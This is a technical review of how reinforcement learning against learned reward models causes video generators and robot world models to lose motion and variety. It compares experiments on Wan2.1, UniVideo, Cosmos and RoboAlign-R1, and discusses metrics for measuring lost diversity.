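Choi and colleagues also trained the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan2.1, but they kept the training method fixed and varied the reward. Their method resembles DiffusionNFT. By default, it has no KL penalty or other constraint to keep the model close to the original, so the reward largely determines what the model learns.

When the reward combined VideoAlign's scores for visual quality, motion quality and text alignment, dynamic degree fell from 54.17% to 2.78%. VBench measures dynamic degree on 72 videos, so 39 videos had motion before training and 2 did afterwards. VBench's overall score also fell, from 76.02 to 71.04, so a developer checking it would at least have noticed that something was wrong.

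Choi and colleagues then replaced the visual-quality score with HPSv3. The overall score rose to 80.39, more than four points above the untrained model, but dynamic degree was only 5.56, or 4 videos out of 72. Dynamic degree is one of the seven dimensions that VBench averages into its quality score, and gains in other dimensions outweighed its drop. A developer who looked only at the overall score would have concluded that training had worked.

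Adding a reward for optical flow, which measures how far pixels move between frames, raised dynamic degree to 75.00 with the same generator and training method. The collapse in the first two runs therefore depended on what the reward left out and was not an unavoidable effect of the method.

### Distributional escape

HPSv3 and VideoAlign score finished frames. In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) studied a latent reward model, which scores the noisy latent partway through denoising and so saves the computation needed to decode it into video. The model takes features from an early part of the generator's own network and passes them to a small added network, the reward head, which outputs a score between 0 and 1. The researchers trained the head on pairs of videos labelled better and worse, then froze it. They trained the generator, again the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan2.1, by backpropagating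 the gradient of the score through the last denoising step.

With no other restraint, the score reached about 0.95 within 20 updates. The videos began to blur around update 15, showed grid-like patterns by update 24 and had collapsed by update 100. In a second experiment, the generator also kept learning to denoise real videos, which slowed the damage. Su and colleagues report these figures for it:

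| Step | Reward | Dynamic degree | Subject consistency | Imaging quality | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 96.35 | 67.91 | 1.16 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 97.04 | 67.07 | 0.76 |
| 1000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 97.59 | 64.23 | 0.74 |

Subject consistency measures how alike the subject looks from frame to frame, so it tends to rise when the subject stops moving. Spread compares how widely generated and real videos are scattered in the reward model's feature space. By the end of training, the generated videos were less scattered than the real ones.

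Su and colleagues call the cause "distributional escape". A reward model learns from a limited range of videos, and its scores are reliable only for similar videos. Training the generator on those scores moves its output outside that range, where the reward model gives high scores but was never trained to tell good videos from bad.

Their comparison of generated and real latents supports this. Generated latents already scored higher than real ones before training (0.666 against 0.551), and the gap widened after 1,000 steps (0.781 against 0.540). In a larger sample from a fixed-reward run, the two kinds formed almost separate clusters in the feature space, with only 1.3% of a latent's nearest neighbours coming from the other kind. Many generated latents lay beyond the high-scoring end of the real ones, where the reward model had no training examples.

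Escape is a convincing explanation for grid patterns, since no real video looks like that, but it is less convincing for stillness, because motionless clips are ordinary. Another experiment by Su and colleagues adds to this doubt. They kept retraining the reward head on the generator's latest videos, so the generator could not easily move outside the head's training data, but they omitted the other safeguards of their full method. Dynamic degree first rose to 89.67, but still fell to 19.44 by step 750. Su and colleagues attribute this kind of drift to a target score of 0.9, which the generator never reached, so the reward kept pushing it at every step.

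The speed of the collapse may also be specific to this design. The reward head uses features from the network being trained, so an update can raise the score by changing those features. A generator cannot alter a separate scorer such as HPSv3 in this way.

Su and colleagues report conflicting figures for a frozen reward at step 500. The table above gives a dynamic degree of 54.17 and an imaging quality of 67.07, but their comparison of methods gives 67.06 for dynamic degree and 60.01 for imaging quality. A further list gives dynamic degree as 68.1. The generator lost motion but kept its image quality in the first set of figures, and lost image quality but kept its motion in the second. Su and colleagues don't explain the difference. Most likely the figures come from separate runs with different settings, since they describe only the first as having the extra training on real videos. They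 also say that the training reward in that set-up showed no clear upward trend over 2,500 updates, although the scores at their chosen checkpoints rise. Both sets of figures show some damage under a frozen reward, but the steady fall in dynamic degree from 68 to 54 to 28 may describe only one run.

### Why still video can earn a better motion score

A more direct test of whether a scorer favours stillness is to remove motion from a video and score it again. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* with 120 edited videos from eight editing models. For example, an editing model told to change a walking person's clothes should keep the person walking.

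Each edit was made into three versions with less motion. One showed every second frame twice, another showed every fourth frame four times, and the last froze the first frame for the whole clip. All three kept the original length and used only original frames, so only the motion changed, not the image quality.

The first reward tested combined scores for following the instruction, resembling the source video and staying consistent over time. In 97% of cases, one of the altered versions scored higher than the original edit. Without the consistency score, this fell to 62%, so much of the bias came from rewarding similarity between neighbouring frames, which is greatest in a frozen clip.

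They also tested the scorer VideoReward, which other papers call VideoAlign. Its motion-quality score was highest for an altered version in 98% of cases, and the average rose from −0.65 for the original edits to −0.13 for the frozen clips. This helps explain why the score rose in Fu and colleagues' experiments as the motion disappeared. The text-alignment score was more reliable and was highest for an altered version in only 22% of cases. Choi and colleagues' VideoAlign reward included text alignment, but its influence in that mixture was too weak to stop motion from collapsing.

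People judged the videos very differently. In a study with 25 raters, 96% of votes favoured the original edit over even the mildest alteration. Annotators in the DenseDPO study preferred nearly static clips, but the moving clips there also had more visible defects, whereas here both versions used the same frames. It is plausible that people dislike defects but not motion, and that scorers trained on their choices learn to treat stillness as a sign of quality.

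Li, Gao and colleagues then optimised the composite reward on UniVideo, a model that can both generate and edit video. In one experiment they left the model unchanged and adjusted only the starting noise of individual videos. Motion fell by 55%, while the measured match with the instruction improved from 0.61 to 0.72. In another they trained the model itself, and motion fell by 28% overall and by 61% among the edits that had originally contained real motion. The 61% figure is based on very few videos. The paper reports a sign test on this subset in which every video favoured the same side, with p = 0.016, which is the value six videos would give.

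Generating several edits and keeping the highest-scoring one caused no comparable loss. This may be because an ordinary batch rarely includes a frozen edit, so the bias has little effect until an optimiser starts producing such videos.

### When the videos keep moving

The same composite reward had the opposite effect on CogVideoX-2b, a text-to-video generator, increasing motion by 19%. On that model, VideoScore, a learned video scorer, reduced motion by 42%, and a reward based on optical flow reduced it by 88%. These percentages are rough because they come from only eight source videos, but they show that a reward can suppress motion in one generator and not in another.

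*Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (2026) reports a similar contrast between rewards. It trains the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1 on pairwise win rates, as in Pref-GRPO, with a KL penalty. Dynamic degree fell when the comparisons came from VideoReward, but rose from 58.6 to 70.8 with a judge that adapts its criteria to each prompt. The fall occurred despite the penalty, and in a much larger model than the one in the experiments above.

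The training method can also affect motion. Choi and colleagues trained SkyReels, a generator that starts from an image, with a mixture of rewards that included one for motion. With DiffusionNFT, the HPSv3 score rose from 3.18 to 6.43 while dynamic degree fell from 64.63 to 47.56. A related method called RAM gave almost the same result. Choi and colleagues' own method used the same rewards and raised dynamic degree to 72.36. However, even before reward training, the model's dynamic degree drops to 47.97 when it uses classifier-free guidance, a common sampling technique that strengthens the prompt's influence. Part of the apparent loss therefore depends on whether the baseline uses guidance.

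Generators can also exploit a scorer without becoming still. In the maze experiments of *Wan-R1*, the judge gave high scores to movement that looked purposeful, so the model learned to move confidently along wrong paths. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) describes general video generators that developed distortions or a marked change of style when trained on a single prompt. In its longer training runs, a generator trained on rewards from the image scorer PickScore soon fell well below its original performance, while one trained on rewards from VideoAlign improved at first and then gradually declined. Stopping the VideoAlign run early could have kept the gains and avoided the later decline.

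Stillness is probably so common in these experiments because many scorers fail to penalise it. HPSv3 scores each frame separately, so it cannot measure motion. Consistency scores rise when frames are alike, and VideoAlign's motion score favours frozen clips. If a scorer requires visible movement, as the judge in the maze experiments did, the generator has to exploit some other flaw.

### Less motion is not the same as less variety

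A single video can show motion, but variety exists only across a set of videos. Suppose a generator makes ten videos from the prompt "a cat in a garden". If all ten are motionless but show different cats in different gardens, the generator has lost its motion and kept much of its variety. If all ten show the same cat leaping over the same wall, it has lost much of its variety but will still score very well on dynamic degree, a measure of motion.

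None of the motion figures above measures how much videos from one prompt differ. Losing motion narrows what a generator can show, since a still video cannot depict different ways of moving, but it is weak evidence about the range of subjects, layouts or viewpoints. In the experiment on starting noise, the optimised videos lost more than half of their motion even though the model and its range of outputs stayed the same.

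Su and colleagues' spread metric comes closest to measuring variety, and it did not follow the same pattern as motion. Nearly all of its fall, from 1.16 to 0.76, came in the first 500 steps, when dynamic degree lost 14 points. In the next 500 steps, dynamic degree lost another 26 points while spread hardly changed. Three checkpoints are weak evidence, but they suggest that the outputs were becoming more alike for reasons other than lack of motion.

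Spread also has two limitations as a measure of variety. It covers videos from many prompts at once, so it could fall because cat videos and boat videos had taken on the same look, even if the cat videos still differed among themselves. And it uses the reward model's own features, so it may miss differences that do not affect the score.

Studies of image generators have measured variety more directly. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu and colleagues used the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct images in a set. With PickScore as the reward, GRPO left less variety without a KL penalty than with one. One generator's Vendi score was 36.9 without the penalty and 43.7 with it, and a second generator's scores were 36.2 and 39.1. Something similar probably happens in video, where the algorithm and often the scorers are the same, but the video experiments here did not test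 this.

### How much depends on Wan2.1

The three experiments with the most detailed figures, by Fu, Choi and Su and their colleagues, all use the same 1.3-billion-parameter generator. Motion collapsed in all three, which shows that the collapse does not depend on a particular scorer or optimiser, but they do not test whether it also happens in other generators. Fu and colleagues measured a dynamic degree of 48.61 for the untrained model, Choi and colleagues 54.17 and Su and colleagues 68.06. These values differ because the studies used different prompts and sampling settings, so results are comparable only within each study.

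Evidence from other generators is more limited. *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025), on a generator outside the Wan family, reports that HPSv3 alone pushed the model towards static video, but it shows only example frames and gives no figure for the loss of motion. The results for UniVideo and CogVideoX-2b include such figures. The UniVideo experiments used 90 to 130 source videos, although the 61% fall comes from only a handful of them, and the CogVideoX-2b results cover eight videos.

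Published results for the HunyuanVideo family don't establish whether training on learned rewards improves motion or reduces it. Xue and colleagues trained HunyuanVideo on VideoAlign and reported a 181% improvement in VideoAlign's motion-quality score. *Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation* (2026) did the same with HunyuanVideo 1.5 and raised that score from −0.59 to −0.41. Both present the higher scores as improvements, and they may reflect better motion. But the score also rises when a clip freezes, so without a separate measure of how much the videos move, it may not distinguish better motion from less motion.

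Relying on one small model may also overstate the problem, since generators that render movement better may gain less reward by reducing motion. Still, the fall in dynamic degree in the 14-billion-parameter Wan2.1 shows that larger models can lose motion too. A fair test would train small and large versions of the same generator on the same reward and compare how much motion each has lost when its reward has risen by the same amount.

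## What has been found in world models built for robots?

There is less evidence from robot world models than from general video generators, and it is more mixed. Li and colleagues found robot videos that scored higher than they deserved, while three other projects report that reinforcement learning improved their models. In Wan2.1, a general video generator, dynamic degree (a measure of how much the videos move) fell as the reward rose. The main results of the four robot projects include no such measure, so they do not show whether the same thing happened there.

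### A reward that hardly rose

Li and colleagues trained robot world models with DanceGRPO, the method of Xue and colleagues, against two general-purpose scorers, VideoAlign and UnifiedReward-Flex. UnifiedReward-Flex adapts its criteria to each prompt, and training against it had increased motion in the 14-billion-parameter Wan2.1. In the robot world models, the rewards mostly fluctuated within a narrow range, and the videos hardly improved. After comparing individual videos with their scores, Li and colleagues concluded that widespread reward hacking dominated the training.

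It is odd to conclude from a flat reward that a model has learned to exploit its scorer, because exploiting it should raise the model's score.

The scorers may also have barely distinguished one robot video from another. If the differences in score were mostly random, their effects would largely have cancelled out, and the model would have learned very little, good or bad, leaving both reward and quality flat. Or one part of the reward may have risen while another fell. Li and colleagues give no figures for these runs that would distinguish between these explanations. The most useful figure would be the share of videos that fool the scorer before and after training, since the model produces some even before training.

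### Four ways to fool a scorer

Li and colleagues sort the undeserved scores into four patterns and give one example of each.

| Pattern | What the robot should do | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Blur, shadow or occlusion hides a physical fault | Lift a red can and a silver can, one in each gripper, and move them to opposite sides of a tray | VideoAlign, out of 1: visual quality 0.79, motion quality 0.56, text match 0.35 |
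| The robot hardly moves | Grip a sofa cushion with the left arm | UnifiedReward-Flex, out of 5: alignment 2.76, physics 3.47, style 2.71 |
| The background is simpler than it should be | Pick up a small green object in a workshop and move it towards a tray | VideoAlign, out of 1: visual quality 0.80, motion quality 0.38, text match 0.76 |
| The action is physically impossible | Open the lid of a cardboard tissue box with both arms | UnifiedReward-Flex, out of 5: alignment 1, physics 3, style 2 |

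The two visual-quality scores near 0.8 show that a video can earn credit for a clean picture while the task goes wrong. The other scores are less worrying. An alignment score of 2.76 is slightly below the middle of a scale from 1 to 5. The judge correctly gave the tissue-box video the lowest possible mark for alignment, since it failed to match the instruction, but wrongly gave an impossible action a middling 3 for physics. VideoAlign gave the video of the two cans only 0.35 for matching its text.

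A middling score can still do harm, because GRPO compares each video only with the others in its group. The nearly still cushion video scored 2.76, so training would strongly reinforce it if the others in its group averaged 2.2, but would make it less likely if they averaged 3.5. Li and colleagues report scores only for the failed videos, so the four cases show flaws the scorers missed but not whether training reinforced them. They also don't report how often each pattern occurred.

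Another weakness of the cushion example is that even a correct video would contain little movement. The prompt describes a gripper already closed around the cushion and an arm making only "slight adjustments" to the cushion's position. The generated video may still show too little movement, but the example would be more convincing if the prompt had included a lift, as the prompt about the two cans did.

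Li and colleagues also describe the risk of narrowing more cautiously in their October revision. In the June 2026 version, they argued that reinforcement learning for world models has advanced mainly by suppressing differences between rollouts, and that this risks a collapse toward "narrow, reward-favored trajectories". Caution is appropriate because they inferred the risk from how earlier methods work, not from a measured loss of variety in each of them. The argument also fits DanceGRPO poorly. Li and colleagues list it among the methods with a KL penalty, but Xue and colleagues leave that penalty out by default.

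### The same scorer with better results

VideoAlign was also the reward for Cosmos-Predict2.5, a family of world models that NVIDIA built for robotics, driving and other physical settings. NVIDIA applied reinforcement learning to the 2-billion-parameter version for 256 steps, generating eight videos per prompt and normalising the scores within each group of eight, as in GRPO. It did this with both the pre-trained model and a merged model that combined the weights of several versions fine-tuned on different kinds of video.

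The reward rose in both cases. For the merged model, the average VideoAlign scores were as follows.

| Starting point of the video | Training | Text match | Motion quality | Visual quality | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Before | 1.69 | −0.46 | −0.01 | 1.23 |
| Text only | After | 1.75 | −0.18 | 0.18 | 1.74 |
| Text and an image | Before | 1.57 | −0.82 | −0.52 | 0.24 |
| Text and an image | After | 1.57 | −0.68 | −0.44 | 0.45 |

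On average, people preferred the model's videos from after training to those from before, which shows that VideoAlign can improve a world model.

The gain was less than half as large when the model started from an image, as robot world models usually do. The first frame fixes the scene, which leaves the model fewer ways to raise its score and may partly explain why Li and colleagues saw their rewards change so little. The range of scenes may matter too. NVIDIA tested its model on a benchmark in which robotics is one of seven domains, and VideoAlign may tell good videos from bad ones more easily when they show streets and people than when they show grippers.

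When generation started from an image, the text-match score did not change, and the whole gain came from motion quality and visual quality. Freezing a clip can also raise VideoAlign's motion-quality score, so the 0.14 rise in that score could mean that the movement improved or that there was less of it.

The human votes make a complete freeze unlikely, since raters in the video-editing experiments of Li, Gao and colleagues strongly preferred moving clips. But a milder loss of motion is still possible, because people may have preferred videos with slightly less movement and fewer visible mistakes, as in the DenseDPO study.

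NVIDIA's engineers also kept training the model to denoise real videos, and they credit this with reducing reward hacking. This is a plausible safeguard but not a guarantee, since Su and colleagues' generator's videos lost motion despite similar training. However, that generator's reward model was unusually easy to exploit.

### Rewards designed for robots

Two other projects built rewards that check whether the robot does its job. *ReWorld* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started with about 20,000 videos from RH20T, a dataset of robot manipulation. OpenAI's multimodal model GPT-4o rated each video from 1 to 6 on physical realism, plausible robot movement, task completion and visual quality. The researchers then looked for pairs of videos of the same task that differed by at least two points on one quality and hardly at all on the other three. For example, two videos might be equally sharp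 and realistic, but only one shows the robot finishing the task.

With some additional pairs, this produced about 235,000 preference examples, which come from GPT-4o rather than people. Peng and colleagues used them to train a reward model with a separate output for each quality. They then used the weighted sum of its outputs to train a 2-billion-parameter Cosmos model that they had already fine-tuned on robot videos. In the task-completion ratings, a robot that never starts a sensible action gets the lowest mark, so a motionless arm should lose points even if the picture is perfect.

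*RoboAlign-R1* uses a different kind of world model, which takes the robot's actions as input and predicts video as a sequence of discrete tokens, much as a language model predicts text. An 8-billion-parameter judge model, trained on 10,000 annotated videos, awards up to ten points: three for following the instruction, two for successful manipulation, two for obeying physics, and one each for realistic contact, smoothness over time, and consistency between action and outcome. A 98-million-parameter copy of the judge scores a video in about 20 milliseconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for the original, so it is fast enough to use in GRPO.

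*ReWorld* reports these scores out of 10 on its own benchmark, before and after reinforcement learning. The last column shows each gain multiplied by that quality's weight in the overall score, which is out of 100.

| Quality | Before | After | Weight | Points added to overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion | 6.1 | 6.5 | 40% | 1.6 |
| Plausible robot movement | 4.2 | 5.6 | 30% | 4.2 |
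| Physical realism | 5.1 | 5.9 | 20% | 1.6 |
| Visual quality | 7.2 | 7.3 | 10% | 0.1 |

The overall score rose from 54.4 to 61.9, and more than half of the gain came from more plausible robot movement. Task completion, which has the largest weight, improved by only 0.4 out of 10. The movement score rewards smooth motion without jitter, so an arm that moves more slowly or does less might also raise it. The small gain in task completion suggests that the arm did not simply stop.

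Comparisons with real recordings gave mixed results. SSIM and PSNR, which measure similarity between individual frames, got slightly worse. Fréchet video distance, which compares the overall distribution of generated videos with that of real ones, improved from 240 to 190. A severe loss of variety across the test set would normally increase that distance, so the improvement is mild evidence against such a loss. Fréchet video distance does not measure how much videos from a single prompt differ.

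*RoboAlign-R1* reports an average score of 8.52 out of 10, compared with 7.74 for iVideoGPT, the best of the other models tested. Because iVideoGPT is a separate model, this difference does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. In a more informative comparison of rewards under matched training, the model trained on the robot-specific reward scored 8.52, about a third higher than the model trained on LPIPS, a measure of perceptual similarity to the real recording. This is strong evidence that the choice of reward mattered, at least by the judge's own standard.

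### When the reward and the test share a judge

*ReWorld* and *RoboAlign-R1* each used nearly the same judge for training and evaluation. GPT-4o supplied the preferences behind *ReWorld*'s reward and graded its benchmark on the same four qualities. In *RoboAlign-R1*, the large judge was used to train the small reward model and also produced the main scores. If either judge overrates slow, smooth movement, training will produce more of it and evaluation scores will rise.

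Peng and colleagues checked their reward model against the judgements of five experts on 300 videos and found 85% agreement, with the lowest agreement, 79%, on physical realism. This supports the reward model's accuracy on existing videos, but it does not show whether the scores remain accurate after a generator has been trained for many updates to raise them.

*RoboAlign-R1* has better independent evidence about the finished model. In a small blinded study, human raters preferred its videos to those of three competitors in 59% to 67% of comparisons and rated another 10% to 14% as ties. Its lead was slightly larger when they judged task success alone. The raters agreed with the judge's ranking, but the study again compared the model with other models, not with the same model before reinforcement learning.

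An experiment with the small reward model comes closer to detecting exploitation. In one version, the researchers trained the reward model once and left it unchanged. In the other, they periodically updated it using the large judge's scores for new videos from the world model. The large judge's final score was 8.09 with the fixed reward model and 8.52 with the updated one. The difference could mean that the world model drifted towards videos that the fixed reward model overrated, or the updated reward model might have given better feedback simply because it was trained on more examples. Reporting the fixed reward model's scores alongside the large judge's would help, because a widening gap between the two would be direct evidence of exploitation.

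### Half a reward can be worse than none

The clearest sign of over-optimisation in these robot studies comes from an experiment by Peng and colleagues. They rewarded the model for only two qualities at a time to find out which parts of their reward mattered.

| Training | Overall benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 54.4 |
| Reward for physics and robot movement only | 49.2 |
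| Reward for task completion and visual quality only | 51.3 |
| All four, with equal weights | 58.2 |
| All four, with the chosen weights | 61.9 |

Peng and colleagues compare the partial rewards with the full one and conclude that all the parts are useful. But each partial reward also left the model with a lower benchmark score than it had before reinforcement learning. If that score reflects true quality, the partial rewards were hackable proxies.

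The comparison gives only overall scores, so we can't tell from it what went wrong in the videos. With a reward for physics and movement only, the robot may have avoided difficult contact with objects, which would make its motion look realistic but leave the task undone. With a reward for task completion and appearance only, objects may have jumped neatly into place. Both explanations are guesses. The partial rewards may also have made training unstable, which would have made the videos worse in every respect.

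Scores in *RoboAlign-R1* make the first guess more plausible. HunyuanVideo-I2V, a general-purpose image-to-video model, was the worst of all the models tested at following instructions and scored lowest for successful manipulation, at 0.40 out of 2. Yet it scored 0.96 out of 1 for realistic contact and 1.56 out of 2 for physics, where the reward-trained robot model scored 1.58. Training a model on contact and physics alone would reward such videos, because a robot that rarely handles anything has few chances to handle it unrealistically.

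### Missing measurements

The projects differ in what their main results can reveal about narrowing.

| Project | Amount of motion | Variety for one prompt | Reward exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | One inspected case | Measured to compare two samplers, not for the VideoAlign runs | Four inspected cases; a test on control clips in the October revision |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | No measure | No measure | Human votes before and after training |
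| Peng and colleagues | No measure in the main results | No measure in the main results | Indirect evidence from partial rewards |
| *RoboAlign-R1* | Only indirectly, through similarity to real recordings | No measure in the main results | Indirect evidence from updating the reward model |

Li and colleagues and NVIDIA both used PAI-Bench, a standard benchmark for physical AI that does not measure how much movement a video contains. It combines a quality score with a domain score. The quality score has eight metrics. Two compare the subject and background with the starting image, two check that they stay consistent between frames, and one measures how smooth the motion is. A video that repeated its first frame throughout would score almost perfectly on all five. The other three measure aesthetic quality, image quality and the match with the prompt. The domain score is based on questions about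 the video's content, so it could detect a missing action.

A model that takes robot actions as input allows a better check, because the recorded video shows where the arm and the can should have gone. If the generated arm stays still, the video will differ from the recording, but the difference may be small when averaged over the whole frame because most of a tabletop scene does not move. *RoboAlign-R1* also compares the moving regions alone. On the RT-1 robot dataset, the average PSNR was 20.5 decibels for whole frames and 16.9 for moving regions. PSNR is logarithmic, so this gap corresponds to roughly 2.3 times as much squared error in the moving regions. *RoboAlign-R1* used this measure to test a method for generating longer videos, but it would also be a sensible way to look for motion collapse during reinforcement learning.

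*RoboAlign-R1* also reports that its scores had a standard deviation of 0.15, against 0.62 for iVideoGPT. More consistent scores are desirable if the videos are good, but they are not evidence of how varied the videos are, because very different videos can earn the same score.

### When the robot learns inside the model

A robot policy can also learn by reinforcement inside a fixed world model, where a scorer labels each generated video as a success or failure. The policy can then benefit from errors in the world model as well as errors in the reward.

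Let v be what would really happen if the robot carried out the actions, and v̂ the video that the world model generates. S is the score from the available judge, and S* is the score that a perfect judge would give. The policy's undeserved reward is

S(v̂) − S*(v) = [S(v̂) − S*(v̂)] + [S*(v̂) − S*(v)]

The first bracket is the judge's error, which is large when the judge records a success even though the can stays on the table in the video. The second is the world model's error. For example, the policy might close the gripper a centimetre short of the can, but the generated video shows the can rising with the gripper. Even a perfect judge would count that video as a success, so improving the reward shrinks only the first bracket.

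Errors of the second kind are likely to favour the policy. Peng and colleagues point out that video models for robots train almost exclusively on successful demonstrations. The training data therefore shows many grippers closing and many cans rising, but few failed grasps from which a model could learn how near the gripper must be to the can.

Optimisation then favours policies whose success the world model overestimates. If 100 policies all lift the can half the time on a real robot, and a world model's estimate of each success rate is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the policy that looks best will appear, on average, to succeed about 75% of the time, although it is no better than the others. Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse because it changes the policy instead of choosing from a fixed set. If the world model counts near misses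 as successes, each update can move the policy further towards them.

The problem also grows with the length of the task, because the world model's errors accumulate from frame to frame. *RoboAlign-R1* reduces this drift by decoding the latest frame every six steps and using it as a new starting image. On RT-1, this lowered the perceptual error by 9.8%. PSNR improved by 0.62 decibels in both the moving regions and whole frames, so it remained just as far below the whole-frame value in the moving regions. That matters for a policy because its success depends on the gripper and the object, which are the things that move.

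Reward training could bias the world model's errors further towards showing success. In *RoboAlign-R1*, half of the ten points are for following the instruction and completing the manipulation, even though the model receives the robot's actions as input. Only one point is specifically for consistency between action and outcome. When the actions would make the gripper miss, a false video of a successful lift could therefore score higher than a correct one. A policy trained inside such a model would learn nothing if every attempt appeared to succeed, and would learn to be careless if near misses appeared to succeed. This problem is inferred from the scoring scheme and has not been observed, and the KL penalty in *RoboAlign-R1* should limit it. Recordings of successful demonstrations could not reveal it, because success is the correct outcome in all of them. *RoboAlign-R1* lists improvement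 of robot policies as still to be validated.

Tests on real robots show that generated video can be useful when the policy has no incentive to exploit it. NVIDIA's engineers recorded 100 demonstrations of a two-armed robot putting an apple into a bowl. They used Cosmos-Transfer2.5, a relative of Cosmos-Predict2.5, to make five versions of each recording with different colours, lighting and backgrounds. A policy trained on these videos succeeded in 24 of 30 trials on the real robot, most of them in scenes that differed from the original. A policy trained with ordinary image adjustments, such as changes in brightness, succeeded in 5 of 30.

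In that experiment, the policy learned by imitating the robot's recorded actions. The video model changed how the table looked but left those actions unchanged, and it did not determine whether the robot had grasped the apple. A policy trained by reinforcement learning relies on the world model to determine this, so success in the apple task is weak evidence that such a policy would not exploit the model's errors. Running successive versions of the policy both in the world model and on the robot tests for exploitation directly. If success keeps rising in the model while it stalls or falls on the robot, the policy is exploiting errors in the model, the judge or both.

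## How can a loss of variety be measured?

Few of the experiments above measured how much the videos from one prompt differ. To measure this, researchers usually run each video through a pretrained network that turns it into a list of numbers, called features, and then use a formula to combine the features of all the videos into one number. This can mislead because the features may reflect differences that don't matter, such as the grain of the table, and the formula may give the same number for very different sets of videos.

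### Average distance between videos

Li and colleagues use DINOv3, a general-purpose image network. They take evenly spaced frames from a video, scale the DINOv3 features of each frame to length one, join them end to end and rescale the result to give one vector, z. For N rollouts of one prompt, the variety is

D = [2 / (N(N − 1))]·Σ_{i<j} (1 − z_i·z_j)

The product z_i·z_j is the cosine similarity of two videos, which is 1 if their features are identical. If three videos have similarities of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.99, their distances are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.01, so D is 0.02. Robot videos from one prompt often give values this small because they share a first frame and most of the picture never changes. We can learn little from D unless we compare it with the same model's value before training.

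Because the frames are joined in order, z_i·z_j is the average similarity between frames at the same position in the two clips. A difference in timing therefore counts as variety. Suppose two eight-frame clips show a gripper that is either low or raised, and frames of the two poses have a similarity of 0.96. If the gripper rises after the second frame in one clip and after the sixth in the other, the clips differ in four frames, and their distance is 0.04 × 4/8 = 0.02. The same distance could separate a lift from the side and a lift from above, or two identical lifts over tables with slightly different grain. Li and colleagues say that the metric does not establish physical validity.

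Averaging the distances between videos can also hide a loss of variety. Ten different lifts, each a distance d from every other, have an average distance of d. Nine identical lifts and one badly deformed video have the same average if the deformed video is 5d from the rest, because 9 of the 45 pairs are 5d apart and the other 36 have a distance of zero. The median distance distinguishes the two sets, since it is d for the first and zero for the second.

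*VBench-2.0* (2025), a benchmark for general video generators, partly addresses the texture problem. It takes 20 videos per prompt and uses VGG19, an older image network, to calculate separate distances for style and content. It then combines them into one diversity score, so studies of lost behaviours should report the content distance separately. The videos are still compared frame by frame, so differences in timing count as diversity.

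### Distance to the nearest neighbours

Su and colleagues measure spread by comparing generated videos with real ones. They take 256 latents of each kind, measure how far each latent is from its ten nearest neighbours of the same kind, and divide the generated distance by the real one. A value below 1 means the generated latents are packed more tightly than the real ones.

The features come partly from the network being trained, so training can change the distances between them. Dividing by the real distance cancels any change that scales all distances equally, but it does not correct for a change that affects only generated latents. Su and colleagues also measure the latents partway through denoising, when noise has a weight of about 59%, so some of the distance may reflect the noise.

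The distance between nearest neighbours measures how tightly videos cluster, but it changes little when a model loses an entire behaviour. If a model drops half of its behaviours and spreads the same number of videos over the rest, each remaining region becomes twice as crowded. With features that vary in ten independent directions, this doubling reduces the distance to the nearest neighbours by only about 7%, since 2^(−1/10) is about 0.93.

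### The Vendi score

The Vendi score estimates how many distinct items a set contains. For n videos, it starts with a table K of the similarity between every pair, in which each video has a similarity of 1 with itself. The eigenvalues λ_i of K/n add up to 1, and the score is

Vendi = exp(−Σ λ_i·log λ_i)

The score is the exponential of an entropy, like the effective number of behaviours for the four lifts, but it doesn't require sorting the videos into types. It is 1 if all n videos are identical and n if they have nothing in common.

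For the three videos with similarities of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.99, the Vendi score is only 1.08. Even if they showed three different lifts, their shared background would make them score as about one video. A researcher can reduce this effect by comparing only the moving regions, or by using a similarity function that falls faster with distance, but should make that choice before seeing the results.

The Vendi score also depends on the number of samples. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) found that the score of real image collections kept rising with sample size up to 20,000 images, so only sets of equal size are comparable. Samples from pretrained generators scored lower than real images at every sample size. A model whose output is less varied than real data after reinforcement learning may therefore have already been less varied before reinforcement learning.

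Kazimi, Dunlop and Yanardag (2025) applied the Vendi score to general video generators in *Diverse Video Generation with Determinantal Point Process-Guided Policy Optimization*. They trained a language model to write varied versions of a prompt and left the video generator unchanged. Across 200 prompts with 20 videos each, the score for Wan2.1 rose from 9.2 to 11.29, while the share of videos with substantial motion stayed at about 39%, so variety can change without a change in the amount of motion.

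Measures of variety can also disagree. Kazimi and colleagues reported two other entropy scores, one for differences in meaning and one for differences in texture, colour and lighting. An intermediate version of their prompt writer, trained only by imitation, raised the Vendi score to 11.05 but lowered the entropy score for meaning from 19.8 to 14.1 and the one for texture, colour and lighting from 39.7 to 17.1. All three scores come from individual frames, so none directly measures differences in movement.

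Human raters can help settle such disagreements. Kazimi and colleagues asked raters to score the variety of sets of four clips from 1 to 5. The final method averaged 4.07, compared with 3.10 for Wan2.1 alone. Raters can ignore trivial differences in texture or timing, but four clips are too few to reveal the loss of an uncommon behaviour.

### Coverage of real behaviour

A set of generated videos can be varied but unrealistic, so some measures compare it with real recordings. Coverage is the share of real videos that have at least one generated video no farther away than their k-th nearest real neighbour. Recall is the share of real videos that fall within the neighbourhood of at least one generated video, where each neighbourhood extends to that video's k-th nearest generated neighbour. A few deformed videos far from all the others can inflate recall because their neighbourhoods are very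 large.

Robot datasets often contain one recording for each starting image and instruction. If that recording shows a lift from above, a model that always lifts from above has perfect coverage. A useful reference set needs several real solutions to the same task in the same scene. *EWMBench* (2025), a robot benchmark, partly meets this need by allowing for several trajectories that reach the same goal.

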